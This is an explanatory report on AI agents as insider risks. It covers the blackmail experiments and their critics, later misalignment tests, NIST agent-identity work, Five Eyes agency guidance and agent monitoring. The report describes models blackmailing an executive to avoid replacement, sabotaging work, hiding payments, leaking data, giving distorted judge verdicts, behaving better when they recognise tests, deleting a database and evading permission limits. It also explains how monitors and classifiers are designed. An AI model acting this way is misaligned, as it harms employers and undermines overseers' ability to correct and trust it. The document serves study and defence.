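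The researchers acknowledged that they had closed off the ethical options, that models preferred those options when they had them, and that they knew of no such behaviour in real deployments. Aengus Lynch, who co-wrote the study, told VentureBeat that permission barriers kept most current systems from doing what the models did in the demonstrations. By the summer of 2026, he and his colleagues could cite a real case, in which an agent published a personal attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its code.

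The control runs are also limited, because a hundred runs without a threat are compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 per cent, which would be alarming in an office with thousands of agents. The experiment shows that these models could act against an employer without an attacker's help, and that certain pressures made them far more likely to do so, but it does not give a useful estimate of the risk from a deployed agent.

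### Contrived scenes and human words

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, July 2025), a paper by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, compares such experiments with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. It describes how a chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan, which her trainers took as evidence of language. The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded every exchange between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers, and found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it. Much of Nim's signing also looked like an attempt to get food by trying one sign after another.

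Summerfield and colleagues think research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that people did not intend, makes similar mistakes. They criticize its overuse of anecdotes, missing control conditions, unclear theory and language that credits models with beliefs and desires. They don't claim that scheming is impossible, or that every criticism fits every study. The criticism about controls applies less to the blackmail experiment, which included runs without the pressures and counted the results.

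Their objection to contrived scenarios applies much better to Anthropic's experiment. They point out that Anthropic admits in the supplementary material that the story ruled out other ways of reaching the goal and put strong pressure on the model. They also argue that when studies give a model conflicting instructions, much of the apparent threat comes from the menacing story. A model told to recommend one dessert, and then told that another is better, might waver in the same way, and nobody would call that a threat to humanity.

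The experiment's control runs don't fully resolve this objection, because removing the pressures also removes the plot. If Johnson has no plan to wipe the model, his affair is an irrelevant detail. The comparison therefore can't distinguish a model that pursues its goal from one that continues a thriller the way thrillers usually go. The researchers conceded something close to this in the original paper. Live Science's *Threaten an AI chatbot and it will lie* reports their warning that placing so many important details together might create a "Chekhov's gun" effect, in which the model tends to use everything it has been given.

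The dispute over wording is harder to settle. Calling something blackmail normally implies that someone wants something and knows that the threat is wrong. Summerfield and colleagues object to the paper's description of models as "willing to intentionally take potentially harmful actions". They compare a model to a stage actor who can play a gangster convincingly without wanting to hurt anyone. The performance doesn't show what the actor wants or how he will behave offstage.

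Salib defends a limited use of such words. He argues that the threat of replacement best explains what the models did, which makes their acts purposeful in a behaviourist sense, but he doesn't claim that they have true intentions or experiences. He quotes reasoning in which GPT-4.5 described using Johnson's affair as its best strategic move, though he acknowledges the doubts about such written reasoning. His better evidence is the difference between the runs with and without pressure, because it doesn't depend on anything the model wrote about itself.

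From this he concludes that the law will soon have to treat AI systems as actors, but that conclusion does not follow from the experiment. A security team can call an email that contains a threat "blackmail", and plan for it, without deciding whether the model wanted anything. Comparing the model to a stage actor should not reassure the team much, though, because the model has a working email account.

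Motive matters more when the team chooses a remedy. A clerk who fears dismissal carries that fear from one task to the next, whereas later work at Anthropic suggests that a model's apparent motive depends heavily on the character its prompt evokes. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) proposes that Claude read the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned about AI from science fiction. In a related test about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Extra training on fictional stories about well-behaved AI systems also reduced misconduct, even though those stories had nothing to do with blackmail.

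These findings support the comparison with acting but don't prove it. The strongest evidence for something like self-preservation comes from the version in which the replacement would have the same goals, because being replaced apparently didn't threaten the model's assigned goal. But many machines in science fiction resist being switched off, so a model continuing a story might do the same.

### Why the blackmail stopped

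Anthropic reports that no Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in this evaluation. This may be because training changed how the models behave, or because the models became better at recognising the test.

Kutasov and colleagues argue for training as a remedy. They trace the problem mainly to the safety training of the Claude 4 models, which consisted almost entirely of chat conversations without tools. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 scenes similar to the tests, in which the assistant always declined to do harm. This reduced the average rate of misconduct in tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime only from 22 to 15 per cent. The rate fell to about 3 per cent when the assistant's answers in the training data also explained the ethical reasons for declining.

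The most informative result came from training on conversations that looked quite different from the tests, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice. A small set of these conversations worked as well as a set of imitation tests about 28 times its size, and the resulting model also did best on a broader assessment of misconduct. Anthropic had finished the initial training of the models in these experiments before it published the blackmail scenario, so their initial training data could not have included it. These results are good evidence that the advice conversations taught the models something more general than the right answer to one test.

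Training a model on scenes that imitate the test was less reliable. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero after this training, but in situations unlike those scenes it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not had the training. A company that looked only at the blackmail score would have rated the two models about equal.

Models' internal activity also provides direct evidence that they recognise the test. Anthropic has developed a method that translates this activity into readable text. In runs where Claude declined to blackmail and wrote nothing about a test, the translation still included phrases such as "a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". When researchers suppressed the internal signs of this recognition in Sonnet 4.5, its blackmail rate rose from 0 to about 7 per cent.

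Recognising the test therefore hid some of the behaviour in Sonnet 4.5. It probably wasn't the main reason the rate fell, because suppressing it should then have brought the rate much closer to 2025 levels. This inference assumes that the researchers suppressed most of the recognition and changed little else, which is difficult to verify. The figure also applies to only one model, whose training had included imitations of the test, and it can't be applied to later models.

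The Next Web (2026) called Anthropic's explanation plausible but doubted that anyone could say whether it was complete. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misconduct was very low but not negligible. However, it thought similar behaviours might exist undetected, and asked for deeper study of the model's ability to tell when it is being tested.

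### Other failures in 2026

Models scored better on the old scenario, but some still misbehaved in new ones. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for new failures in 14 models from six developers. In their simulations, some models secretly altered work they had objected to, and others helped a company founder hide a payment from investors. One model coached an employee to pass confidential information to outsiders.

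The follow-up partly answers the criticisms in *Lessons from a Chimp*. Lynch and colleagues report how often most of the failures recurred, treat the models' written reasoning with caution, and vary the conditions to see what changes. They also warn against using the rates to rank models, because they developed each scenario by trying it on particular models until something interesting happened. With 20 runs per model, a model that scored zero could still have a true rate of up to about 14 per cent.

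Their results cast some doubt on the idea that a model behaves well when it suspects a test. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered with the work in 11 of 20 runs of one scenario. In 12 of the 20 runs, it had written that it might be in a test. It interfered in 7 of those 12 and in 4 of the other 8. The sample is small, but it shows no sign of the restraint that Claude Opus 4 showed in 2025 when it concluded it was in a test.

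Lynch and colleagues also had models judge whether other models had followed their operator's instructions. The results bear on Martin and Mercer's suggestion that AI systems could report on one another like colleagues. In every case the judged model had refused on ethical grounds, so the correct answer was no. When the prompt warned that this answer would be used to train such refusals away, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong answer in 85.6 per cent of calls. When the prompt reversed the consequence, the figure fell to 16.7 per cent. A stricter definition of the task cut the errors under the original warning to 6.7 per cent, mostly because Mythos Preview then declined to answer.

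Judges from other developers made far fewer errors, between about 1 and 14 per cent. This supports Martin and Mercer's advice to use models from different vendors. But the researchers chose refusals that Claude models tend to regard as morally important, and another vendor's model might distort its answers on some other subject.

### What a clean record predicts

Employers look at past conduct because they expect a person's character to last. A clerk who has handled cash honestly for ten years will probably do so next week, and a new employer can ask her old one how she behaved. Debts or a grievance may still change how she acts, so past conduct is an imperfect guide for people too.

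The blackmail experiment shows how badly the same reasoning can fail for a model. The models behaved well in almost all of the control runs, where nothing was wrong in the office, but the same models blackmailed Johnson in most of the runs that included the pressures. If the retailer's agent has processed 10,000 ordinary refunds correctly, the retailer has learned a good deal about how it handles ordinary refunds but much less about what it would do if its instructions set it against the company.

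A single run is also a poor guide to how a model will behave, even in the same situation. In the scenario with the founder's hidden payment, GPT-5.5 helped him in some runs and refused in others. In one run it helped him at first, then used his own laptop to warn the investors. An employer could learn something about an employee's character from any one of these acts, but the useful evidence about the model is how often each outcome occurs over many runs.

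The record may also belong to a different model. If the retailer replaces Claude Opus 4 with a later Claude model but keeps the agent's name, login and permissions, the access log will show one continuous account, although the blackmail rate of the model behind it has fallen from 96 per cent to zero. Nothing in the account would reveal a rise in that rate either.

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) nevertheless calls the comparison with human insiders "precise". It compares the agent to an employee who has absorbed a subtly wrong version of the organisation's goals, passes every audit and goes wrong only in unfamiliar conditions. It concludes that no test before deployment can detect such an agent. This is true by definition, because the category includes only agents that behave correctly when tested, and it doesn't show how many such agents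 exist. The work on Sonnet 4.5 also shows that researchers can sometimes bring out hidden behaviour before deployment by altering the model's internal activity to suppress its awareness of being tested, which an employer cannot do to a job applicant.

Most companies that buy an agent can't do this either, because it requires access to the model's internals. But they can at least test the agent in situations where its instructions conflict. Benjamin Wright, who also co-wrote the 2025 study, told VentureBeat that the most important step was to be careful with agents' permissions and to keep people overseeing them. The retailer's agent, for example, needs access to customers' messages but not to the executives' mail, where it might find something like Johnson's affair.

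## NIST's project on identities for AI agents

An agent's identity has to record more than a name if a company can replace the model behind the agent's account without leaving a trace in the log. Since February 2026, NIST has been working on what else an identity needs. Its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence builds sample security systems from commercial products and publishes guides to building them. The centre's concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), proposed producing such systems and guides for agents, so that agents are "known, trusted, and properly governed".

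### What the concept paper covers

Booth and colleagues wrote the paper to find out whether a demonstration project would be useful and what it should include, not to impose rules. They proposed five areas of work: telling agents apart from people, deciding what agents may do, linking each agent to the user who delegated authority to it, logging what it does, and tracking where its prompts and data came from.

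The project covers systems that take instructions, fetch further information, process it and possibly act on it. It excludes standalone language models and retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents before answering. It also leaves out agents from untrusted outside sources, because a company has more control over its own agents. The retailer's refund agent would be in scope, but a shopping agent that a customer sends to the retailer's website would not. The suggested test cases are all inside organisations and cover security analysis, software development, and office work such as managing calendars.

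The paper doesn't presume that an agent is a new kind of actor. Its title puts "software" and "AI agent" side by side, and one of its questions is how AI agents differ from other software agents. Most of the standards it lists were in use for ordinary software before companies had AI agents to manage:

| Standard | What it does |
|---|---|
| Model Context Protocol (MCP) | Lets AI models find and use outside tools and data in a consistent way |
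| OAuth 2.0 and 2.1 | Provide tokens that give a program limited rights to use a service |
| OpenID Connect | Adds information to OAuth about who has logged in |
| SPIFFE and SPIRE | Give running programs identities that they can prove cryptographically |
| SCIM | Automates creating, updating and removing accounts across systems |
| Next Generation Access Control | Decides access from the attributes of users, data and policies |

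Booth and colleagues also planned to apply NIST's guidelines on zero trust, digital identity and token protection. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on token protection.

NIST's other questions are harder. One is what information an agent's identity must include, and whether that information should be fixed or last only for a task. Another is how to apply least privilege when nobody can fully predict what the agent will need to do. A third is how an agent could convey the intent of its actions, which ordinary service accounts never had to do.

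### What NIST has concluded so far

The paper received more than 600 responses, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. The centre has released a summary of them through its project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. Two of the centre's staff also used the responses in an August 2026 blog post, NIST's *Back to the Future*.

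Most of the post is about old mistakes. People share their passwords with agents or give them keys that work for months. Companies grant overly broad access, run agents on employees' computers under the employees' accounts, and expect a person to approve so many requests that he stops reading them. Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, who wrote the post, want companies to treat agents as "first-class entities", each with its own identifier, credentials and permissions, bound to the user or system that operates it. They think existing ways of delegating access can handle many uses.

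They expect more difficulty with consumer agents. If a customer gives a shopping agent her password for a retailer's website, the retailer may be unable to tell that a program is doing the shopping. It also didn't create the agent and can't require it to register. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets login standards, is looking at ways to issue credentials to agents and bind them to their users, but NIST says this work is in its early phases. NIST also expects people to keep sharing passwords unless the secure method is equally easy.

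Some respondents wanted to go further, including Aegis Labs (2026), which told the centre that agents are a third class of actor, alongside humans and service accounts, and need their own authorization model. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) found that people who answered a separate NIST request about the security of agents were more moderate. They widely agreed that established cybersecurity principles remain relevant but need adapting.

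Companies that sell identity products were also prominent in that separate consultation. The Technology Policy Institute (2026) lists Okta, which called for "first-class digital identities", along with Twilio, GoDaddy and Cloudflare. Their advice may be sound, and NIST's staff say much the same, but a rule that every agent needs an identity would bring these companies customers.

In October 2026 NIST published ten design principles as *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). As Biometric Update summarises them, each agent should have a distinct identity traceable to whoever launched it, with access that is minimal, temporary and revocable. People should be involved when the stakes are higher, and the agent should be unable to alter its own log. The tenets cover consumer as well as enterprise uses, so the project has broadened since February. NIST acknowledges that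 current standards and technology do not fully meet all ten.

In mid-November the project page listed the status as "Soliciting Comments", with feedback accepted on a rolling basis. The page now uses the term "SI agents" because a September executive order requires federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* reports that in September the centre outlined a demonstration in software development. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), which announced a conference talk for 10 November, still described the demonstration project as planned. The centre has not yet published the practice guide, which will include example systems that companies can copy.

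### How an agent gets and loses access

Suppose the retailer introduces an agent that files expense claims. Omar, a buyer, has come back from a trade fair with a folder of receipts and wants the agent to handle them. With the standards on NIST's list, the process could run as follows:

1. **Registration.** An administrator enters the agent in a directory with a name, a purpose, a list of permissions and a human owner, here the head of the expenses team. SCIM can then create matching accounts in the other systems the agent uses.
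2. **Authentication.** When the agent starts, SPIRE checks facts about the running program, such as which machine it is on, and gives it a short-lived cryptographic credential. The agent presents this credential to prove which program it is.
3. **Delegation.** Omar logs in himself and agrees that the agent may file a claim for him. He doesn't give it his password.
4. **Token.** The company's authorization server issues a token that names the agent and Omar, the permitted action, the service that should accept the token, and a time when it expires.
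5. **Log entry.** The expenses system checks the token, accepts the claim and records both names.
6. **Revocation.** The owner can disable the agent when the company no longer needs it or when something goes wrong.

SPIFFE, the framework that SPIRE implements, identifies the program. OAuth covers what the program may do and for whom. Companies need both, because a correctly identified agent might not be allowed to access Omar's receipts, and a token that permits access to them might have been stolen.

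Theft is a real concern because anyone who holds an ordinary OAuth token can use it. An extension called Demonstrating Proof of Possession requires the holder to show that it also has a secret key, which makes a stolen token much less useful. Short token lifetimes also help. If a token lasts 15 minutes and the expenses system doesn't check back with the authorization server, a disabled agent could keep working for up to 15 minutes. With a key that never expires, it could keep working until somebody noticed and replaced the key.

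Revocation also stops only future requests. It does not recover a payment or a file that the agent has already sent outside the company.

### One expense claim, two logs

Suppose Omar's £214 hotel bill is in the folder twice, as a PDF and as a photograph, and the agent claims £428. How Omar gave the agent access determines what the finance team can find out.

| In the log | The agent uses Omar's login | The agent has its own identity |
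|---|---|---|
| Who made the request | Omar | The expenses agent |
| On whose behalf | Not recorded | Omar |
| Permission | Everything Omar may do | File one claim of up to £500 |
| When access ends | When Omar changes his password | 7 p.m. the same day |

In the first case, the log lists two claims for Omar's hotel under his name. Omar says he didn't make both, and nothing else in the log supports or contradicts him. FedScoop describes the same gap in government systems. To stop the agent, the finance team has to lock Omar out as well.

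The second log shows that the agent filed the claim with authority from Omar, so the team can suspend the agent while he keeps working. It also shows that the £500 limit was working and that the false claim was under it.

Neither log shows why the mistake happened. Omar may have asked the agent to claim everything in the folder, the agent may have failed to recognise a duplicate, or a receipt may have contained hidden instructions to enter it twice. To tell which happened, the team needs the prompt and the documents the agent read, so it matters that Booth and colleagues included tracking data flows in the project. The agent's own explanation would be weaker evidence, for the reasons that apply to a model's written reasoning generally.

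The concept paper proposes linking agents to specific users to maintain accountability for what automated systems do. The agent's identity makes the act traceable, so the finance team knows to speak to Omar and the head of the expenses team, and perhaps to the company that supplied the agent. Biometric Update goes further and writes that the tenets treat every agent as "an accountable identity in its own right", which claims too much because the agent can't pay back £214.

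### Commercial directories

A company with hundreds of agents needs somewhere to keep these records. Microsoft's Entra Agent ID gives agents identities in the directory service that many companies already use for staff accounts. For the expenses agent, such a directory can hold the name, owner and permissions in one place, so an administrator doesn't have to search several systems when the owner leaves the company. An agent's directory entry is a technical record and implies much less than the employee records that the software company Lattice planned to give AI systems.

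Directories shared between companies are a different problem. GoDaddy, which sells domain names, has proposed an Agent Name Service that would tie an agent's identity to a domain. That could help the retailer check which company an outside agent belongs to, but the retailer would still have to decide whether to sell to it.

A directory also lists only the agents that have been registered. If Omar installs an agent on his laptop and gives it his own account, it may never appear there, so the directory may miss the agents his company most needs to find. NIST's staff say that agents on employees' computers make a central record hard to keep.

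Surveys that support the sale of such products need careful reading. SC Media's *6 ways teams can leverage zero-trust to manage AI agents*, a contributed column, reports that 53 per cent of organisations say agents go beyond their intended permissions. That figure doesn't separate agents that used carelessly granted permissions from agents that got round the access system. In the first case, the access system worked as configured and the company should tighten the grant, while the second is a security breach. A directory would help mainly with the careless grants.

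Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (2026) cites research by IBM, which sells security products. The research found that organisations with a lot of ungoverned AI paid $670,000 more per breach on average. Those organisations may have been careless in other ways too, so the figure does not show how much registering their agents would have saved them.

### What counts as the same agent

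A personal identity works because it stays with one person. An employee who changes job title or address is still the person who signed last month's expense claim, and will probably remember signing it. An agent's identity is tied to a record in a directory, and almost everything the record refers to can change.

The concept paper's diagrams show the agent and the model as separate components. The agent is a program that fetches tools and data, while the model does the reasoning, often on another company's computers. SPIRE checks the program, so the agent's credential could stay valid after the developer updates the model or somebody edits the prompt. Booth and colleagues ask whether an identity should be tied to particular hardware or software, but not what should happen to that identity when the model changes.

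SpruceID (2026), an identity vendor, suggested in its comments that a company should attach the identity to the environment in which the agent runs, together with the agent's capabilities. This is convenient to manage, but it ties the identity to the environment rather than to the agent itself, so whatever runs there next could inherit the first agent's access.

A better comparison is with a position, such as duty manager. The key to the safe stays the same when a new person takes the shift, and the log may record only that the duty manager opened the safe. This works because the company vets each person who takes the job and keeps a rota. For an agent, the equivalent would be a stable name plus a version number for the model, the prompt and the tools, with new tests whenever one of them changes. If every edit created a new identity, the company would have to grant permissions again each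 time and would find the agent's history harder to follow.

Monitoring has the same problem. Help Net Security reports that Gee Rittenhouse of Amazon's cloud business and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, advise companies to collect at least 30 days of an agent's normal behaviour before tuning anomaly detection rules. If the developer replaces the model in the fifth week, the rules will still be based on the old model's behaviour. The company could then get false alarms about harmless changes, or miss a harmful one because it resembles something the old model did.

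Security software often flags an employee who appears to log in from two countries within an hour, but copies of an agent can legitimately run in both at once. The retailer might run 20 copies of the expenses agent under one name at the end of the month. If each copy may approve £2,000 of claims a day and keeps its own count, together they can approve £40,000 a day. The company needs one running total for all the copies, and a separate identifier for each run so that an investigator can tell which copy did what. NIST's staff note that companies often deploy short-lived agents but don't always give them equally short-lived credentials.

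Then there are sub-agents, which an agent creates to do part of its work. Suppose the expenses agent starts one to convert Omar's foreign receipts into pounds. The safe rule is that authority can only shrink as it passes along:

sub-agent's permissions = what Omar may do ∩ what the expenses agent may do ∩ what the sub-agent's task needs

The symbol ∩ means an action must be on every list. Omar may read his purchase contracts, but the expenses agent may not, so the sub-agent can't either. The expenses agent may file claims, but the sub-agent doesn't need to file claims to convert currency, so it gets only the amounts and dates.

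This rule is hard to enforce with current standards. NHIMG, an industry site about non-human identities, says OAuth can handle one party acting for another, but the chain of authority can break when one agent delegates to a second, which calls a third. NIST's staff point to Transaction Tokens, a specification still in development, as a way to carry the original authority down the chain and narrow it at each step. Infosys' *Enterprise AI identity and access architecture* adds that an agent may act for several people within one task. If the expenses agent prepares a travel report from the claims of Omar and his manager, each may be entitled to see some of the data but not the combined result. Booth and colleagues also raise this issue, which has no obvious equivalent with an employee's badge.

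An employee who wants a badge for a helper also has to get it from someone else in the company, and that delay gives the company a chance to object. An agent may be able to create a sub-agent in less than a second, so the retailer has to decide in advance whether the agent may do so, how many it may create and what they may inherit.

### Permissions for work nobody can foresee

Least privilege is simple for a backup script, because an engineer can read the script and list the files it needs. The expenses agent's needs are harder to list in advance. At first it needs only to read a folder of receipts and create a claim. Then it needs access to Omar's mailbox, because one hotel emailed its bill, and to the web, because an airline provides receipts only through its website. Each request is reasonable, and the administrator who wrote the first list of permissions could hardly have known about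 the airline.

By this point the agent has three things that Rittenhouse and Johnson warn against combining in one agent: access to sensitive data, a way to communicate outside the company, and exposure to content from untrusted sources. The mailbox contains sensitive data, the web connection leads outside, and anyone can send a receipt with hidden instructions in it. A reviewer who considered each permission separately could have approved all of them. One remedy is to split the work so that the agent that reads incoming receipts cannot access the rest of the mailbox or send anything out.

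If the administrator refuses the extra access, the agent may report that it couldn't finish. But NIST's staff warn that an agent with strictly limited authorization may still look for another way to reach its goal, such as a forgotten credential or a software vulnerability. A narrow permission list therefore works only if the company has also removed unintended access.

The agent could ask for approval whenever it needs something new. SpruceID proposes that such requests go to a human approver or another authorized agent, and that each request should make sense without its context. The drawback is that a human approver could receive too many requests. If the agent needed three extra approvals for each of 400 claims a month, a finance clerk would receive 1,200 requests a month. NIST's staff compare the result to an attack in which criminals send login prompts to someone's phone until the person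 taps "approve" to make them stop. Sending the requests to a second agent would spare the clerk but bring back the risk of two approvers with the same weaknesses.

Rittenhouse and Johnson would sort requests by their consequences. A separate policy engine would deny every tool use unless a rule allowed it, let low-impact actions proceed when confidence is high, and send high-impact actions to a person. NIST's staff describe other ways to reduce interruptions. A person can approve a plan for the whole task in advance. Rich Authorization Requests, an extension to OAuth, also allows more precise grants, such as one claim by Omar for up to £500, whereas an older token might simply have given the agent write access to the expenses system.

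These methods reduce the problem but don't remove it, because somebody still has to decide which actions are high-impact before knowing what they'll be. Even reading a web page, which seems harmless, can leak Omar's email if the page's address contains the contents of his mailbox.

### A valid login and a bad decision

An identity system can work correctly while an agent makes a destructive mistake. The SC Media column reports that in April 2026 a coding agent deleted PocketOS's production database and backups after a credential mismatch. A better identity for the agent might have made the deletion easier to trace, but the company would still have lost its data unless someone had also restricted the agent's access to the backups. Rittenhouse and Johnson recommend keeping backups in storage that the agent's credentials can't reach.

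An attacker can exploit the same gap. Security engineers call a program a "confused deputy" when someone who lacks its authority gets it to use that authority for them. A flaw called EchoLeak could have let an outsider direct a Microsoft assistant in roughly this way. Biometric Update reports that, under NIST's tenets, preventing such an attack requires delegation, least privilege, separation of policy from the agent's reasoning, and access decisions that follow fixed rules. Several of these measures depend on identifying the agent, but the expenses system can't determine from the agent's identity whether a request came from Omar or from text in a receipt.

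A reader who commented on NIST's August post went further, arguing that companies can't simply extend identity management to agents, because permissions control an agent's reach "but not what the agent does with the permission". Permissions don't control what employees do with them either. Omar has permission to claim for his hotel and could deliberately claim twice. The risk of losing his job gives him a reason not to, but the agent has no job to lose, so the company needs some other basis for its confidence in the agent.

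The Box Commons' *Comment on NCCoE AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) proposes certification as that basis. It argues that an agent's identity is incomplete without verified information about its behaviour, and that agents should need a behavioural safety certificate before acting in sensitive settings. It also proposes linking the certificates to insurance. A certificate could be useful, but only for the combination of model, prompt and tools that the certifier tested. The retailer would probably do better to handle Omar's hotel bill with a rule in the expenses system that rejects a second claim for the same night, which would also catch Omar.

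## Guidance from six national cyber security agencies

Some security controls record who acted, such as an agent's identity record, and others work without that information, such as a rule that rejects duplicate hotel claims. Six government agencies recommend both kinds in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. The cyber security centre of the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD's ACSC) wrote it with CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA) in the United States, and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. NSA (2026) announced the document on 30 April and CISA (2026) on 1 May. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes it as the first cyber security guidance on AI agents from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of those five countries.

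### Five kinds of risk

The agencies begin with privilege, because an agent's permissions limit the damage it can do. In their example, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its finance systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at launch. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, then gets the agent to change contracts and approve payments. This is a confused deputy attack, and in the log the agent's actions look like normal, trusted activity. The main remedy is least privilege, which means giving the agent only the permissions it needs, with temporary credentials for high-impact actions.

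Design and configuration mistakes can undo carefully set permissions. The agencies describe a customer-support agent that checks its permissions at startup and then relies on that result. When an attacker compromises a third-party scheduling component, the agent can still use account functions that should have required a new check. Poor separation between systems then lets the attacker reach the agents that handle billing and refunds. The agencies want a central policy service to check every request, and barriers between agents so that a break-in at one doesn't spread.

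To illustrate behaviour risks, the agencies imagine an agent that installs software updates. Someone outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a security patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both because its permissions allow it. The agencies would deny agents write access to logs and require a person to approve any request to delete them. Those measures wouldn't help with another of their examples, in which an agent told to maximise a system's uptime switches off security updates to avoid restarts, though nobody has attacked it or asked it for anything improper. That agent needs explicit prohibitions and pre-release tests for such shortcuts.

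Structural risks come from the connections between agents. Suppose one agent plans, another looks things up and a third acts. A small flaw makes them pass unclear tasks back and forth until the system slows down, one agent starts inventing results, and the others accept them as fact. Then an agent picks a malicious tool, which feeds harmful instructions back into the group. No agent in this example is malicious, so an insider programme that looks for one bad employee would not find a culprit. The agencies recommend isolating agents from one another, limiting their computing resources and restricting them to approved tools.

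The same division of work makes accountability difficult. If several agents together approve a payment that turns out to be wrong, each log may cover only a fragment of the decision. The agencies recommend a single audit log for all exchanges between agents. A log doesn't determine who is liable, so the organisation also needs the policies they recommend, which set out in advance who owns the risk and who is legally accountable.

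### Software with its own identity

The agencies describe AI systems as "fundamentally IT systems" and want organisations to secure them within existing cyber security frameworks. They also tell developers to build each agent as "a distinct principal", meaning a party that a computer system can identify and give permissions to. These positions are compatible because ordinary software, such as a backup script, can also be a principal.

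Some of the agencies' measures make sense only for software, such as returning an agent to an earlier version or requiring cryptographic proof that it is running unmodified code. Others resemble staff management, such as separating duties, granting more independence over time, and keeping a trust score that falls after unusual behaviour. A trust score has the same weakness as any clean record. The agencies caution that governance designed for people doesn't always transfer to agents.

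The agencies are less consistent about motive. They write cautiously of actions that "humans would interpret as" deceptive, then report that some systems have hidden their true intentions. Their proposed control doesn't require knowing an agent's motive, because it compares the agent's stated plan with the system's record of its actions.

The agencies advise organisations to start by using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, then add access and independence gradually and withdraw them after failures. Organisations should also consider simpler alternatives, including getting rid of a low-value process. For instance, the retailer could let customers change their own addresses on its website, so its agent would no longer need permission to edit them.

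This restriction is in tension with the document's opening, which notes that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence. Much of the later advice concerns high-impact actions, which organisations following the restriction would seldom let an agent take. The Australian directorate has since advised organisations on using agents for cyber defence, which is not a low-risk task. According to GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence*, the directorate again recommends human approval for sensitive actions and giving agents more independence only as confidence grows.

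### What monitoring an agent involves

ASD's ACSC and its partners want organisations to log nearly everything about an agent, including its prompts, tool calls, memory use, written reasoning and permission changes. They concede that such logs become large and repetitive, which makes useful information hard to find.

A company that buys an agent may not be able to see its prompts or reasoning, so *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) uses only the calls that pass through a gateway between the agent and its tools. The gateway records each call's input and output, and the order of the calls.

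Written reasoning can also mislead a monitor. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a language model classifier that checks what the company's coding agent is about to do. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but none of the agent's other text, because the agent might use it to persuade the classifier to approve something dangerous. Investigators may still want to read the reasoning afterwards.

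To recognise unusual activity, a monitor needs a baseline, a record of what is normal. The system in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) keeps baselines in 16 categories for people, programs and datasets. It raises an alert when something happens for the first time, such as a program contacting a new outside address, or when a volume is far from its average. It measures that distance as a z-score:

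z = (today's count − usual average) ÷ usual variation (the standard deviation)

If the retailer's agent reads 300 customer records on an average day, with a standard deviation of 40, then a day with 900 records has a z-score of 15, which exceeds almost any threshold.

Liu and colleagues build their baseline from the order of an agent's steps. Their software splits past records into short, stable sequences, and a language model summarises when each one applies. In a simulated clinic, for example, patients with knee or arm pain are sent to orthopaedics. The software flags steps in an unfamiliar order and familiar steps that don't fit the facts, such as sending a patient with foot pain to ear, nose and throat.

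In its best clinic test, this method caught 96 per cent of abnormal cases. It also caught 132 of 140 altered sequences in a technology company's internal attack exercise. The agents tested had narrow jobs with fairly fixed steps, which makes a baseline easier to build. The clinic scores imply that about half the test cases were abnormal and that the software wrongly flagged about 3 per cent of the normal ones. That false alarm rate would be a serious problem in live traffic, where nearly everything is normal.

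Fixed rules can also trigger alerts, for instance when an agent's permissions change or the system denies one of its requests. The agencies recommend that software then pause the agent or reduce its access automatically, and that agents stop and call a person when a situation is uncertain. Claude Code originally stopped and handed over to the user after three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session. If no user was present, it shut down. The retailer needs a similar arrangement overnight, when the agent is answering email and the head of customer service is asleep. Software could suspend the agent immediately, and a named person could decide when to restart it.

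### Where methods for staff fall short

Monitoring employees for insider risk is already difficult. *Rising From the Ashes* (2026) notes that each person's normal behaviour shifts over time, and that analysts need to know someone's role and current task to judge an unusual action. Existing systems also produce far more false positives than analysts can review.

Agents leave analysts much less time to respond. An agent that makes five requests a second completes 3,000 in the ten minutes someone might take to look into an alert. Nitin Pillai of Appgate said at a December 2026 event that the usual practice of investigating before intervening may be too slow, MeriTalk reports. Pillai has an interest in saying so, because Appgate is developing an automatic kill switch for agents, but slow investigation is a real problem. In July 2026 OpenAI took about a week to establish that its own agents had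 probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. However, a false alarm could cause an automatic switch to shut down an essential service. MeriTalk adds that organisations could keep a person in charge of stopping mission-critical systems.

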